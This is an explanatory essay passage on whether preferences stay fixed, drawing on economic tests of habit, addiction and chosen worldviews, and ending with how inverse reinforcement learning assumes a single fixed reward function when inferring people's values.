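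Random spending can pass the test even with an ordinary number of goods. Crawford and Tian simulated shoppers facing prices as varied as those in grocery records from 2,100 Denver households. With ten purchases, more than 90 per cent of random spending patterns passed once there were nine goods. With fifty purchases, 95 per cent passed at twenty goods. Passing is therefore weak evidence that tastes stayed the same, though these figures don't measure the chance that the test would miss a change in tastes, because people whose tastes have changed don't spend at random.

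Economists can make the test harder to pass by assuming that people rank some groups of goods separately, so that how much they spend on clothes, for example, doesn't affect how they rank foods. With 24 goods and ten purchases, nearly every random pattern passes the ordinary test. Crawford and Tian found that at most 7 per cent pass if the goods fall into six separate groups of four. But a failure might then mean only that people don't group goods that way.

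### Smokers and their habits

Economists can instead test whether past purchases change later tastes in a regular way. Crawford used data on 2,388 tobacco-buying households from a Spanish survey that followed households for up to eight quarters between 1985 and 1997. In his simplest habits model, a household has the same utility function in every quarter, and its utility depends on what it buys that quarter and how much tobacco it bought the quarter before. Smoking now therefore changes how much the household will want tobacco later, and the household takes this into account.

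Past smoking has no market price, so Crawford's method splits each quarter's tobacco price into two hidden parts, one for the value of smoking to the household now and one for the harm or benefit it brings next quarter. A household passes if some split allows a single utility function to fit all its purchases.

He compared this with GARP and with a "life-cycle" model, in which households have no habits but plan their spending perfectly across quarters. He also calculated how often simulated shoppers who spent at random would fail each test. The last column shows how far the pass rate for each test exceeds the rate for random behaviour, which is how the economist Reinhard Selten had suggested judging a theory.

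| Model | Households that pass | Random shoppers that pass | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tastes (GARP) | 97.2% | 96.1% | 1.1 |
| Life-cycle, no habits | 4.6% | 3.1% | 1.5 |
| Tobacco habit, one quarter's memory | 24.4% | 24.6% | −0.2 |
| Tobacco habit, two quarters' memory | 91.3% | 79.8% | 11.5 |
| Habits in all goods, one quarter's memory | 98.5% | 90.9% | 7.6 |

Almost all households pass the test for fixed tastes, but random spending would pass nearly as often. Five times as many households pass the test with one quarter's memory as pass the life-cycle test, but that is no better than chance. The model with two quarters' memory performs best, though only modestly better than random spending. Crawford is more favourable and concludes that habits explain household behaviour reasonably well. He notes that the records may be slightly wrong because he had to use national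 prices and interest rates. Half of the households that failed the one-quarter test would have passed if the interest rate had differed by about half a percentage point.

The model becomes easier to fit as its memory lengthens, and once the memory covers the whole record, any record passes. *I'll never forget my first cigarette* (2013) instead treats a habit like a durable good, which past smoking builds up and which wears away over time. This model predicted Spanish cigarette purchases better than both the short-memory and the life-cycle models.

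A good fit still wouldn't prove that past smoking changed anyone's tastes. A smoker's enjoyment of a cigarette today may depend on the ones she smoked last month, which is habit formation, or on the ones she expects to smoke later, which is anticipation. Crawford and Polisson's *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability* (2013) showed that a finite record of prices, interest rates and purchases can't distinguish the two unless economists assume a particular form for the utility function.

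### How much did the taste for tobacco change?

Another approach is to let tastes change without any rule and work out the smallest change that would explain the record. In *Prices versus preferences*, Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015) did this for smoking in Britain. They wrote a person's utility at time *t* as *v*(*q*) + αₜ*q*₁, where *q* is everything the person buys and *q*₁ is the amount of tobacco. The function *v* never changes, but αₜ can rise or fall as the person likes tobacco more or less. Although the model allows a change of taste in only one good, they proved that it can explain any finite record in which the amount of that good is different every time.

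If we assume that only tea's appeal to Nora can change, and take her January tastes as the baseline, her February purchase of four packets of tea at £2 each conflicts with those tastes because she could have bought four coffees for £4. The conflict disappears if she behaved as though tea cost less than £1 a packet, since the four teas would then have seemed cheaper than the coffees. So by February she must have been willing to pay over £1 more for a packet of tea than her January tastes would imply, and possibly much more.

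Adams and colleagues applied this to people who were between 25 and 35 in 1980, using every second year of a national spending survey up to 2000. Tobacco became much more expensive relative to other goods over those years, so people might have smoked less without any change in taste. The researchers divided people by whether they had stayed at school past the minimum leaving age, and then into light, moderate and heavy smokers. The survey covered different households each year, so the researchers had to assume that people kept the same rank, with heavy smokers remaining the heaviest.

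Higher prices alone couldn't explain the fall in smoking in any of the six groups. Among light and moderate smokers, tastes shifted away from tobacco significantly more for the more educated than for the less educated. Heavy smokers showed no clear difference by education, and in several years the tastes of the less educated among them may not have changed. When the researchers also took drinking into account, the tastes of people who smoked and drank heavily had changed very little.

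Some of what the researchers call taste may be belief. In 1984 about 26 per cent of people surveyed thought smoking caused heart disease, and by 1996 about 81 per cent did. Someone who learned this might be willing to pay less for cigarettes even though she valued her health as much as before, and the method would record this as a change of taste.

### Tests on whole populations

Economists can let everyone's tastes change freely and still have something to test if they observe many people. In *Nonparametric Analysis of Dynamic Random Utility Models*, Kashaev and Aguiar (2022) developed a test that lets each person's utility function differ in every period. To see how choices could fail such a test, suppose that two large groups, picked at random, each have £8 a head to spend on the same day. One group faces Nora's January prices, and everyone in it buys four coffees. The other faces her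 February prices, and everyone in it buys four teas. Both groups should contain the same mix of tastes, but no ranking leads to both purchases, so no mix could explain the result.

This argument works only if the mix of tastes does not depend on the prices people have faced. If one group had faced cheap tobacco for a year and become addicted, the groups would no longer be comparable. Tastes may therefore change from day to day for any reason except people's own purchases.

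Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, tested whether people in couples have the same preferences as single people, which is a different kind of stability. Economists often assume they do, because surveys record what a couple buys but not who wanted it. Hubner clearly rejected the assumption in Dutch data on 605 couples and 463 single people. In Russian data, he could reject it at the usual 5 per cent level for only two of ten combinations of years, but he thinks this is partly because prices varied too little or the samples were too small. He didn't follow anyone from single life into a relationship, so the difference could have been there beforehand, as part of it was for the German army recruits.

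### Which kind of stability the standard test needs

Crawford notes that GARP requires only one connection between periods, stable preferences over the same set of goods. This is the first of the three senses of "fixed", stable over the record. Nora's choices can change her tastes, as long as they do so only after the last purchase on the list. If a friend's recommendation changes her tastes halfway through, her record may fail GARP even though her choices didn't cause the change. Her record may also fail if her tastes change by a fixed rule, since Crawford points out that someone who fits his habits model perfectly can violate GARP.

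A forecast, like the one in the Danish study of car taxes, also requires tastes to stay stable after the recorded choices end, as McPherson (1984) observed. Nora's purchases this year could change her tastes and make a forecast for next year wrong, even if those purchases fit a single ranking perfectly.

The tests assume that the chooser's ranking of the goods, as the economist lists them, stays the same. Her record of choices could therefore fail the tests even if her values never changed, as happened with the dinner guest.

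## What do economic models of changing preferences keep fixed?

Since about 1970, economists who think tastes change have built several models of how this happens. Each model contains some part that stays the same while the person changes. An observer who uses such a model has to infer that part from the person's choices and then rely on it to predict later ones.

### Habits that people don't foresee

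In the simplest models, what people consume changes what they want later, and they don't foresee this. The economist Robert Pollak published one such model in 1970, and the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker published another in 1971. In Pollak's model, past consumption sets the amount a person has come to need, and she gets satisfaction only from what she consumes above that amount.

Suppose Nora has £12 a month to divide between coffee and everything else, each costing £1 a unit. Each month she needs half as much coffee as she drank the month before. If she drinks *c*, needs *h* and buys *y* of other things, her utility is log(*c* − *h*) + log *y*. She does best by buying the coffee she needs and splitting the remaining money evenly between extra coffee and other things. In the first month she has no habit and buys 6 coffees. In the second she needs 3 and buys 7.5, in the third she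 buys 7.875, and her monthly purchases gradually approach 8.

Nora's ranking changes as she develops the habit. At first she prefers 6 coffees and 6 other things to 8 and 4, but later she prefers 8 and 4. The formula stays the same, including the rule that half of last month's coffee becomes this month's need. Her choices therefore change her tastes, but they do so by a fixed rule. An observer who worked out that rule from the first few months could predict her later choices.

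Von Weizsäcker asked whether economists could treat the point where such a person settles as a choice from a single long-run ranking. In Nora's case they can, because whatever coffee costs, she ends up spending two thirds of her money on it, just like someone who had always maximised *c*²*y*. Pollak answered in 1976 that with more than two goods such a ranking exists only in special cases, and that even then it doesn't show what is good for the person. Nora's habit illustrates his second point. When she has settled at 8 and 4, the coffee she drinks beyond her need, multiplied by her other purchases, comes to 4 × 4 = 16. If she had settled at 6 and 6, it would have been 3 × 6 = 18. She ends up worse off by her own formula because each month she ignored how her coffee would affect her need the next month.

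That comparison treats the formula as one utility function of three things (coffee, other goods and habit) instead of a new utility function every month. We can't tell from Nora's purchases which description is right, because she never looks ahead and would buy the same things either way. Which description we use matters once people foresee how they will change.

### Practice as an investment

Stigler and Becker chose a single utility function. In their model, people ultimately want what they produce from their purchases with their own time and skill, such as the appreciation of music, rather than the purchases themselves. A listener produces an amount *M* of appreciation from the time she spends and her "music capital", which she has built up through earlier listening and education. Her utility function, which depends on *M* and everything else she produces, never changes. As her capital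 grows, appreciation takes her less time to produce, and she consumes more of it for the same reason that people buy more of a good when its price falls.

Stigler and Becker used the same idea for changes that look much less like learning. In their model, a heroin user takes the drug to produce euphoria, but each dose reduces the capital that produces it, so later doses do less. Euphoria becomes more expensive and the user consumes less of it. But if the user's demand for euphoria barely responds to its cost, the user will take more heroin to get it. Insensitivity to price therefore leads to addiction, whereas people usually think that addiction makes users insensitive to price. Stigler and Becker also argued that old people adopt new ways more slowly than young people because they have more skill in the old ways and fewer years to benefit from new skills, not because they want different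 things.

Suppose that an evening's cello practice is worth *S* − 3 to Nora, where *S* is the number of earlier sessions, and that television is always worth 0. Her first eight sessions are then worth −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, a total of 4. If she has at least eight free evenings and takes the later sessions into account, she will start. If she compares only tonight's options, she will choose television, because a first session is worth −3. She will then face the same comparison tomorrow, so she will never start. Her choices differ between the two cases even though her tastes are the same in both and never change.

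Far-sighted Nora practises on the first evening even though she enjoys it less than television. She would have paid 3 to avoid practising if nothing had followed from it, so an observer who inferred from her choice that she enjoyed it more would be wrong. Evenings when she watches television are just as hard to interpret, because even a Nora who looks ahead might not start practising if she cares less about later evenings. If she gives each evening a tenth less weight than the one before, the eight sessions are worth about −0.27 to her in advance.

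News about the future would help the observer work out why Nora practises. Suppose she learns before she starts that she has to return the cello after five evenings. If her reason for practising was to enjoy later evenings more, she won't begin, because the first five sessions are worth −5 in total. If she already enjoyed practice more than television, she would play on all five.

People can also look ahead, make a plan and then fail to follow it. Shefrin (2025) reviews models in which people give extra weight to the present, so the function they use to judge a whole plan changes as time passes. Suppose Nora counts today in full and every later day at 0.4. On Sunday, eight sessions starting on Monday are worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so she plans to start. On Monday, the first session, worth −3, counts in full, while the other seven, worth 7 in total, still count at 0.4. The plan is now worth −3 +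 0.4 × 7 = −0.2, so she watches television. Her ranking of the two plans has reversed overnight, although what she gets from each session and the 0.4 weight have stayed the same.

### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, turned Stigler and Becker's idea into a full model of how consumption develops over time. A person's utility at any moment is *u*(*y*, *c*, *S*), where *c* is her consumption of the addictive good, *y* is everything else, and *S* is a stock that represents past use. Leaving aside anything she spends on getting rid of the stock faster, it changes according to

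d*S*/d*t* = *c* − δ*S*,

so new use adds to it and a proportion δ wears off. She chooses a plan for her whole life that maximises

∫ *e*^(−σ*t*) *u*(*y*, *c*, *S*) d*t*

within her lifetime budget, where σ measures how heavily she discounts the future. An extra cigarette is then worth smoking only if the pleasure covers its full price, meaning the price in the shop plus the future harm from a larger stock.

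People sometimes assume that someone becomes addicted whenever past use makes the next dose more appealing. In this model that isn't enough, because a far-sighted person also sees the harm growing. Near a steady level of consumption, past use raises present demand only if

(σ + 2δ)α_cS > −α_SS.

Here α_cS measures how much a larger stock adds to the appeal of one more unit now, and −α_SS measures how quickly further additions to the stock become more damaging, including through lost earnings. Suppose α_cS is 2, α_SS is −1 and δ is 0.2. If someone's σ is 0.05, the left side is 0.45 × 2 = 0.9, which is less than 1, so smoking more this year leads her to smoke less later. If someone's σ is 0.2, the left side is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is more than 1, so smoking more now leads her to smoke more later. Only the second person is open to addiction, although the sole difference between them is how much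 they care about the future. As σ grows without limit, only the sign of α_cS matters, and the person behaves much like the people in Pollak's model.

Becker had relaxed his position on discounting. In a 1977 footnote, he and Stigler wrote that a consistent belief in stable preferences implies not discounting the future at all. By 1988, he was using differences in discounting to help explain why some people become addicted and others don't.

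When the effect of past use is strong enough, the steady level of consumption becomes a threshold. People slightly above it consume more and more, while people slightly below it consume less and less until they stop. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why people tend to smoke heavily or not at all, why strong addictions end abruptly, and how divorce or job loss can start an addiction that outlasts the stress. So two people with identical utility functions and almost identical pasts could be a heavy smoker and a non-smoker ten years later. An observer who saw only the tenth year would probably conclude that only one of them likes cigarettes.

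This model keeps the utility function, the discount rate and the law governing the stock fixed. The stock itself changes, which changes how the person ranks a cigarette against other things at a given moment.

### Cigarettes and milk

Becker and Murphy tested the model with Michael Grossman in 1994, using cigarette sales in American states between 1955 and 1985. In its simplest form, their equation was

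*c*ₜ = *a*₀ + *a*₁*c*ₜ₋₁ + *a*₂*p*ₜ + *a*₃*c*ₜ₊₁,

where *c* is consumption and *p* is price in the year shown. If smoking is a habit, people who smoked more last year will smoke more this year, so *a*₁ should be positive. If smokers also look ahead, expecting to smoke more next year should make them smoke more now, so *a*₃ should be positive too. Something else might make people smoke more in all three years, so the researchers used past and future prices to isolate the part of consumption that price changes explained.

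Both numbers were positive. A permanent 10 per cent rise in price cut smoking by about 4 per cent at first and 7.5 per cent in the long run. The larger long-run fall makes sense if a smaller stock of past smoking gradually weakens the desire for more. The ratio of *a*₃ to *a*₁ should measure how much smokers care about next year compared with this one, but it implied that they discounted the future implausibly heavily.

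In 2004, Auld and Grootendorst's *An empirical analysis of milk addiction* applied the method to Canadian national data on milk, eggs and oranges. All three appeared to be rationally addictive, and milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes. They then simulated consumption without addiction and found that the method often detected addiction anyway, especially when consumption changed slowly from year to year. If milk drinking changes gradually, last year's consumption and next year's will both resemble this year's, whether or not anyone is planning ahead.

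Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, think the fault lies in the equation and not in the theory. Infinitely many paths of consumption satisfy it, and all but one of them eventually explode. They derived a different equation for the one stable path, in which this year's consumption depends on last year's consumption and on past, present and future prices. People who look ahead should respond to next year's price, and people who merely have habits should not. When they reanalysed the Canadian data this way, only cigarettes passed:

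| | Effect of last year's consumption | Effect of next year's price | Standard error of the price effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.88 | −0.14 | 0.015 |
| Milk | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Eggs | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Oranges | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

This is a better test, but milk fails it only narrowly. The estimated effect of next year's price is twice as large for milk as for cigarettes, but the milk estimate is too imprecise to pass the test. With a few decades of annual figures from one country, that isn't strong evidence that milk drinkers ignore the future.

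Even a clear pass would show only that smokers look ahead. A smoker who expected her tastes to change, and disliked the prospect, would also respond to next year's price. People who look ahead may still predict wrongly. *Preference Discovery* cites a 1995 study by George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler in which people failed to predict changes in their own tastes. Real smokers probably fall between Pollak's consumers, who foresee nothing, and Becker and Murphy's, who foresee everything.

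### Institutions

In all these models, people's preferences change through what they themselves consume. In 1998 the American economist Samuel Bowles reviewed evidence that markets, workplaces and other institutions change preferences too. He argued that economists who compare institutions shouldn't take preferences as given. Economists call preferences *endogenous* when they arise or change inside the process being studied.

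Some of his evidence came from the sociologists Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler, who followed American men for ten years and found that those whose jobs let them use their own judgement came to value self-direction more, both for themselves and for their children. He also cited anthropologists' finding that societies that store a lot of food, such as herders and farmers, tend to train children to be obedient and responsible, while hunters and fishers put more emphasis on independence.

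He also discussed experiments in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People offered less when the experimenters described the same game as an exchange between a seller and a buyer. This doesn't by itself show that markets make people meaner. People may think a sale calls for different behaviour, just as Sen's dinner guest thought being offered the last apple did. Bowles held that preferences must last and carry over to other situations to explain anything, and Kohn and Schooler's results come closer to meeting that standard.

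To explain how institutions have such effects, Bowles drew on models of cultural evolution, in which people tend to pick up traits that are common around them or seem to serve others well. In a simple model, a fraction *p* of the population is cooperative, and cooperative people do better than the rest by an amount *d*. The fraction changes each year by *kp*(1 − *p*)*d*, where *k* is how readily people copy success. If half the population is cooperative, *k* is 0.1 and *d* is 2, the cooperative share rises to 55 per cent in a year. If a new institution rewards selfishness, so that *d* becomes −2, the share falls from 50 to 45 per cent.

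In this model, the rule by which people copy values stays fixed, and it describes the whole population. Nobody plans the change in values, and it serves nobody's higher aim. An observer who inferred people's values under one set of institutions would therefore also need to know how values spread to predict behaviour under another.

### Choosing an outlook

Unlike these models, *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) lets people decide to want different things. They adopt "worldviews", which shape how they judge their experiences. At any time a person does whatever ranks highest under her current worldview, and she also picks her next worldview. She can mix worldviews in any proportion.

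She needs some standard for picking one, and the model supplies it. A person considering a new worldview works out what she would do if she held it, and then scores that action as

(1 − λ) × its value by the new worldview + λ × its value by her present worldview.

She adds up these scores over the future, giving later periods less weight, and chooses the worldview with the highest total. λ lies between 0 and 1, and a low λ means she is ready to judge a future life by the standards she would have while living it, which the economists call mindset flexibility.

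Suppose Nora currently has a restful outlook, on which an evening of television is worth 6 and an evening of practice 1. She could adopt a musical outlook, on which practice is worth 10 and television 2. Each evening scores 6 if she stays as she is. If she changes, she will practise, and each evening will score 10(1 − λ) + λ = 10 − 9λ. She therefore changes if λ is below 4/9. With a λ of 0.3 she takes up music at once, although she has built up no skill and no prices have changed. With a λ of 0.6 she keeps watching television. Once she has the musical outlook she won't go back, because her evenings score 10 and returning to the restful outlook could never score more than 6.

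Some changes happen gradually. Suppose that by Nora's old outlook an evening of overtime is worth 5 and an evening off is worth 1, while by a more relaxed outlook overtime is worth 6 and an evening off is worth 9. The relaxed outlook makes her happier whatever she does. She can put up to four sevenths of the weight on it and still prefer overtime, so she can enjoy some of its benefits without doing anything her old self would dislike. In the model, if λ is above about 0.46, she will change in steps and keep working late until the last step. An observer would see no change for some time and then a sudden one. Someone watching Murdoch's mother-in-law would similarly have missed her change of heart, in her case altogether.

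A temporary policy can also change people permanently. Bernheim and colleagues prove that if a government bans an activity for long enough, people in a situation like the one in the first example will adopt the worldview that suits the alternative and keep it after the ban ends. If Nora's television broke down for several weeks, even a fairly inflexible Nora might decide to learn to love the cello. Her behaviour before the breakdown would then be a poor guide to what she would do after the repair.

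Whether this standard amounts to a fixed higher-level ranking depends on λ. If λ is 0, Nora picks the outlook that will satisfy her most by that outlook's own standards, and she would rank the outlooks the same way whatever she valued now. If λ is close enough to 1, she judges almost entirely by her present outlook, and she keeps it permanently if every other outlook would make her less happy doing what she already does. The relaxed outlook would make her happier doing overtime, so in that example she still leaves the old one, in steps. Whenever λ is above 0, Nora's standards change when her outlook does, so no single utility function describes what she is trying to achieve over her life. Because her present and future selves may disagree about what should happen next, the economists have to analyse the model as a game between them.

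Several things still stay fixed, including the list of available worldviews, the values each one assigns, the weight on later periods and, in the basic model, λ. The formula also adds values from different worldviews, so they need a common scale. Nora's choices don't supply one, just as they didn't for Pettigrew's weights.

In an extension, people also choose λ. The economists show that in the gradual case, anyone who keeps enough of her old outlook to go on behaving as before will also make herself as inflexible as possible, to stop her later self from changing too quickly. But she uses her present λ to make this choice, so the model still needs a standard that she already has.

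### Does the fixed character just move up a level?

A critic could say that economists have only moved the fixed character to a place where it is harder to see, and Becker more or less agreed that they had moved it. *Accounting for Tastes* (Becker 1996) divides the influences on people into personal capital, which comes from their own past experiences, and social capital, which comes from other people. Becker accepted that people's rankings of ordinary goods shift as these stocks of capital change. The ranking that stays stable covers goods and stocks together, and he called it the extended utility function. So Nora's ranking of the cello and television can change freely, as long as her ranking of combinations such as "the cello, after seven sessions" stays the same.

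It is less clear that the fixed part should be called character. Dabbs (2021), in *Virtue Non Est Disputandum*, builds a Becker-style model in which virtue is a form of human capital, a tool rather than a taste. On that approach, an honest woman and a swindler could have the same utility function and differ only in how much virtue they have accumulated. Honesty, patience and curiosity are what people usually mean by character, and here they would belong to the part that changes. In Stigler and Becker's version, the part that never changes is the same in everyone, so it can't be what makes Nora the person she is.

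The usual defence is that a fixed function at the top is only a convenient way to write down an orderly change. This is true and easy to prove. Given everything Nora has done up to a certain evening, we can write a function that gives 1 to whatever she does next and 0 to everything else. She always maximises it, whether she is forming a habit, aspiring to love music or converting to a new religion. Because such a function would fit anyone, it presumes nothing about Nora, but it also can't predict what she will do the next evening. Some AI researchers use a more useful version of this device when they add a person's character to the description of the situation.

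Economists get predictions by limiting how a person's past can affect their choices. Becker and Murphy let the past matter only through a single number, *S*, which decays at a constant rate, and this assumption could be false of real people. Claims about higher-level standards can also be tested. In *Revealed deliberate preference change*, Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze study people who decide which features of their options should count. They prove that such a person's changes fit a single "meta-preference", a ranking of ways to choose, exactly when the changes satisfy two conditions that an observer can check. An earlier version, *Revealed Deliberate Preference Changes* (2020), gives the example of an employer who stops discriminating by race. For a fixed meta-preference to justify this change, the employer has to make race irrelevant to every later choice, so a single later decision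 based on race alone would count against it.

The defence also fails when economists use the function to judge whether a change was good for someone. Suppose each cello session also makes Nora more dissatisfied with her playing, which makes every later evening worse by 1, whatever she does that evening. Practice is still worth *S* − 3 more than television on any evening. If she is short-sighted and her teacher pushes her through the first four sessions, she will carry on by herself with or without this dissatisfaction. But with it, her first eight sessions are worth 4 − 28 = −24 instead of 4. She would therefore make the same choices whether the cello had made her life better or worse.

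Stigler and Becker similarly conclude from their model that someone who takes heroin with an accurate view of the consequences is better off than if others had prevented it. This follows almost automatically if the user has one utility function for the whole of life, because the user chose the best plan by that function. But if heroin changes what the user wants, somebody has to decide whether the earlier or the later wants should count. Neither the model nor the user's behaviour settles this, so the conclusion depends on assuming that the utility function is fixed.

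Economists have tried to rely less on choices when they judge welfare. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, consider people who feel guilt, pride or anxiety about choosing itself. They redefine each option as the sensations it produces, and they measure welfare by combining people's choices with their reports of how they feel. The reports add evidence that choices alone don't provide, but the method still requires people to value sensations consistently. Dold (2018), in *Back to Buchanan*, would reject any such foundation. Following Buchanan, he argues that people constantly form new preferences as they choose, so economists can't measure welfare by how well people satisfy a given set of "true preferences". Emmett has written, in Knight's style, the reply that Knight might have made to Stigler and Becker.

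Dold's objection is strongest against models that assume a complete list of what a person could become. The chooser in Bernheim and colleagues' model can compare outlooks only because she knows how she would value her evenings under each one. Callard's music student can't make this comparison, because she doesn't yet know what she will value in a symphony, and neither can the prospective parents in Paul's example. An economist could add the student's eventual outlook to the list afterwards, but an observer who wanted to predict her choices would have needed it there before she started.

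## Where does inverse reinforcement learning assume a fixed reward?

AI researchers who infer values from behaviour model a person much as Becker and Murphy do, as someone trying to get the largest total reward over time. They describe her circumstances as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states she can be in, the actions open to her, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so a researcher who thinks the past matters has to include it in the state. A reward function completes the model. The person follows a policy, a rule for what to do in each state.

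In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell assumed that the observed policy was optimal and asked which reward functions would make it optimal.

A reward of zero everywhere is always consistent with an agent's choices. If nothing Nora does earns her anything, every policy earns the same total, so whatever she did was optimal. Amin and Singh (2016) explain in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* why no single experiment can rule this answer out. Someone who cares about nothing may do anything, including exactly what a keen cellist would do, so an algorithm that always recognised indifference would have to mistake the keen cellist for someone indifferent.

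To rule out constant rewards, Ng and Russell preferred a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. Researchers still need a similar rule. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), a constant reward also fits the data, so the researchers choose the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy they know or assume to be much worse.

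Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change which choice is best, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the more general point that an observer who only wants to know the best policy can accept any reward function that leads to it. To resolve the rest, the usual advice is to watch the agent in several different environments. An observer who can't tell whether Nora likes the cello or dislikes the room with the television in it could move the television. But this works only if her reward is the same in every environment, and observing her in more of them takes longer, which gives her reward more time to change.

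### One reward function in every factor

Ng and Russell's observer assumes that the person never makes a mistake. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), dropped that assumption and assigned a probability to each possible reward function instead of choosing one. They used probabilities because a typical record contains too little information to identify a single reward function. In their example, an agent keeps taking an action that leads at random to one of three states, and a high reward in any of the three would explain the behavior.

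To calculate the probabilities, the observer needs to know how likely each choice would be if a given reward function *R* were the true one. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*; *R*) be the total reward the person can expect if she takes action *a* in state *s* and does the best she can afterwards. The observer assumes that the chance of an action rises exponentially with this number. For a record of states *s*ᵢ and actions *a*ᵢ, this gives

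*P*(record | *R*) = ∏ᵢ [ *e*^(β*Q*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ; *R*)) / Σ_b *e*^(β*Q*(*s*ᵢ, *b*; *R*)) ],

which is the form used in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The sum in each denominator runs over all the actions *b* she could have taken. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always chooses the best. The observer multiplies this likelihood by how plausible *R* seemed beforehand and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from the same kind of model, with one unknown reward function behind the whole set of demonstrations.

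Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that an agent's values are fixed, or "stable over the record," by using the same reward function, *R*, to explain every choice. Each factor in the product has its own state and action, but *R* has no subscript.

Giving each of Nora's evenings its own reward function, without limiting how the functions can differ, would not help. The observer could explain every choice perfectly by supposing that she overwhelmingly wanted whatever she did that night, but would have no basis for forecasting the twenty-first evening. Economists face the same problem when they let tastes change without limit between purchases.

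### Nora's twenty evenings

Suppose every evening is the same state, tonight's choice doesn't affect which state Nora is in tomorrow, and β is 1. Then her chance of practising is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)), where *d* is her reward for practising minus her reward for television. She practised on two of the first ten evenings and eight of the next ten.

If an observer uses one reward function for all twenty evenings, the best fit is a 50 per cent chance of practice, so *d* is 0. The observer could instead fit each half separately. The log-likelihood in the table is the natural logarithm of the probability of the exact record under the fitted model, so a number closer to zero means a better fit.

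| | Evenings of practice | Fitted *d* | Log-likelihood | Chance of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All evenings pooled | 10 of 20 | 0 | −13.86 | 50% |
| First ten alone | 2 of 10 | −1.39 | −5.00 | 20% |
| Last ten alone | 8 of 10 | +1.39 | −5.00 | 80% |

The two halves together have a log-likelihood of −10.01, so the record is about 47 times as probable on the split account as on the pooled one. The pooled forecast gives a 50 per cent chance that Nora will choose the cello the next evening, while the forecast from the last ten evenings gives 80 per cent. The pooled observer concludes that Nora doesn't mind which she does. On the split account, she was never indifferent, because she clearly preferred television at first and the cello later.

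A model with two numbers will always fit at least as well as a model with one, so some of the improvement would be expected even if she had not changed. If her ten evenings of practice had fallen at random among the twenty, the two halves would be at least this uneven only about 2 per cent of the time. That is fairly good evidence of a change if the observer had a reason to divide the record after the tenth evening, such as knowing about a recital. It is weaker evidence if the observer tried every possible division and kept the best one.

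The pooled observer can't detect whether Nora changed, because it multiplies the probabilities of her choices, and the product is the same in any order. If she had alternated between the cello and television for twenty evenings, each value of *d* would have had the same likelihood as under the actual order. The likelihood is also the same whether a friend's recital or her own practice changed her.

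Pooling can also make a change in Nora's values look like a failure to act on them. The observer can learn only the product of β and *d*, since the model always multiplies them together. Someone who felt sure from other evidence that Nora loved the cello would have to explain the even split by setting β to 0, and would conclude that she chose at random.

### A fixed policy is a different assumption

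Ramachandran and Amir also assumed that the person's policy is stationary, meaning that whenever she is in the same state she does the same thing, or has the same chance of doing it, regardless of the date or what has happened to her before. They further assumed that she isn't exploring to learn what her options are like. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, describe a stationary policy as the standard assumption in the field and point out that people violate it whenever they are still learning a new task.

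A policy can change while the reward stays the same. Suppose Nora has to play at a wedding on the twenty-first day and will forget anything she practises more than ten days ahead. Her goal of playing well at the wedding stays the same for all three weeks, but she has good reason to practise only in the last ten days. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows for this. When a task has a last step, a person's best action can depend on how many steps remain, and researchers assume a stationary policy only when the task goes on for ever.

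A person's reasons can also change while her policy stays the same. Nora could practise every evening for a year, at first to please a parent and later for love of the music, and an observer would have no sign of the change.

Researchers can therefore drop the assumption of a fixed policy and keep the assumption of a fixed reward. They can let Nora learn, or plan around a deadline, as long as they work out what she would do at each stage if *R* were true. The same *R* still appears in every factor. Much of the work on demonstrators who learn relaxes only the assumption of a fixed policy, so its success with people who change their behaviour isn't evidence that it would work for people who change their values.

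### A person who knows what she wants

Lawrence Chan recalls in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that in the early to mid 2010s many people expected inverse reinforcement learning to help make AI safe. The most naive version of the plan, which everyone involved knew had problems, was to infer a reward function for human values from a huge record of behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximise it.

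*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats inferring a person's reward as a game between the person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only she knows what it is. The robot has to infer it from what she does. She knows the robot is trying to do this, so she can sometimes earn more reward by acting in ways that teach it.

In one example, a woman makes two items and then a robot makes many more. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, while the robot can make 90 of either or 50 of both. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52. Two paperclips are worth 1.04 and one of each is worth 1, so if nobody were watching she would make two paperclips. But a robot that assumed she was just making the items she valued most would conclude only that θ is above 0.5, and its best guess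 would be to make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that understands she is signalling a θ near 0.5 will make 50 of both, worth 50.

An observer who assumed that the person was only doing what was best for her at the time would misread the hint as a sign of indifference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore drop the assumption that she behaves as she would alone, but they keep the fixed reward. They define θ as static, unlike the changing state of the world, and the person learns its value before she acts.

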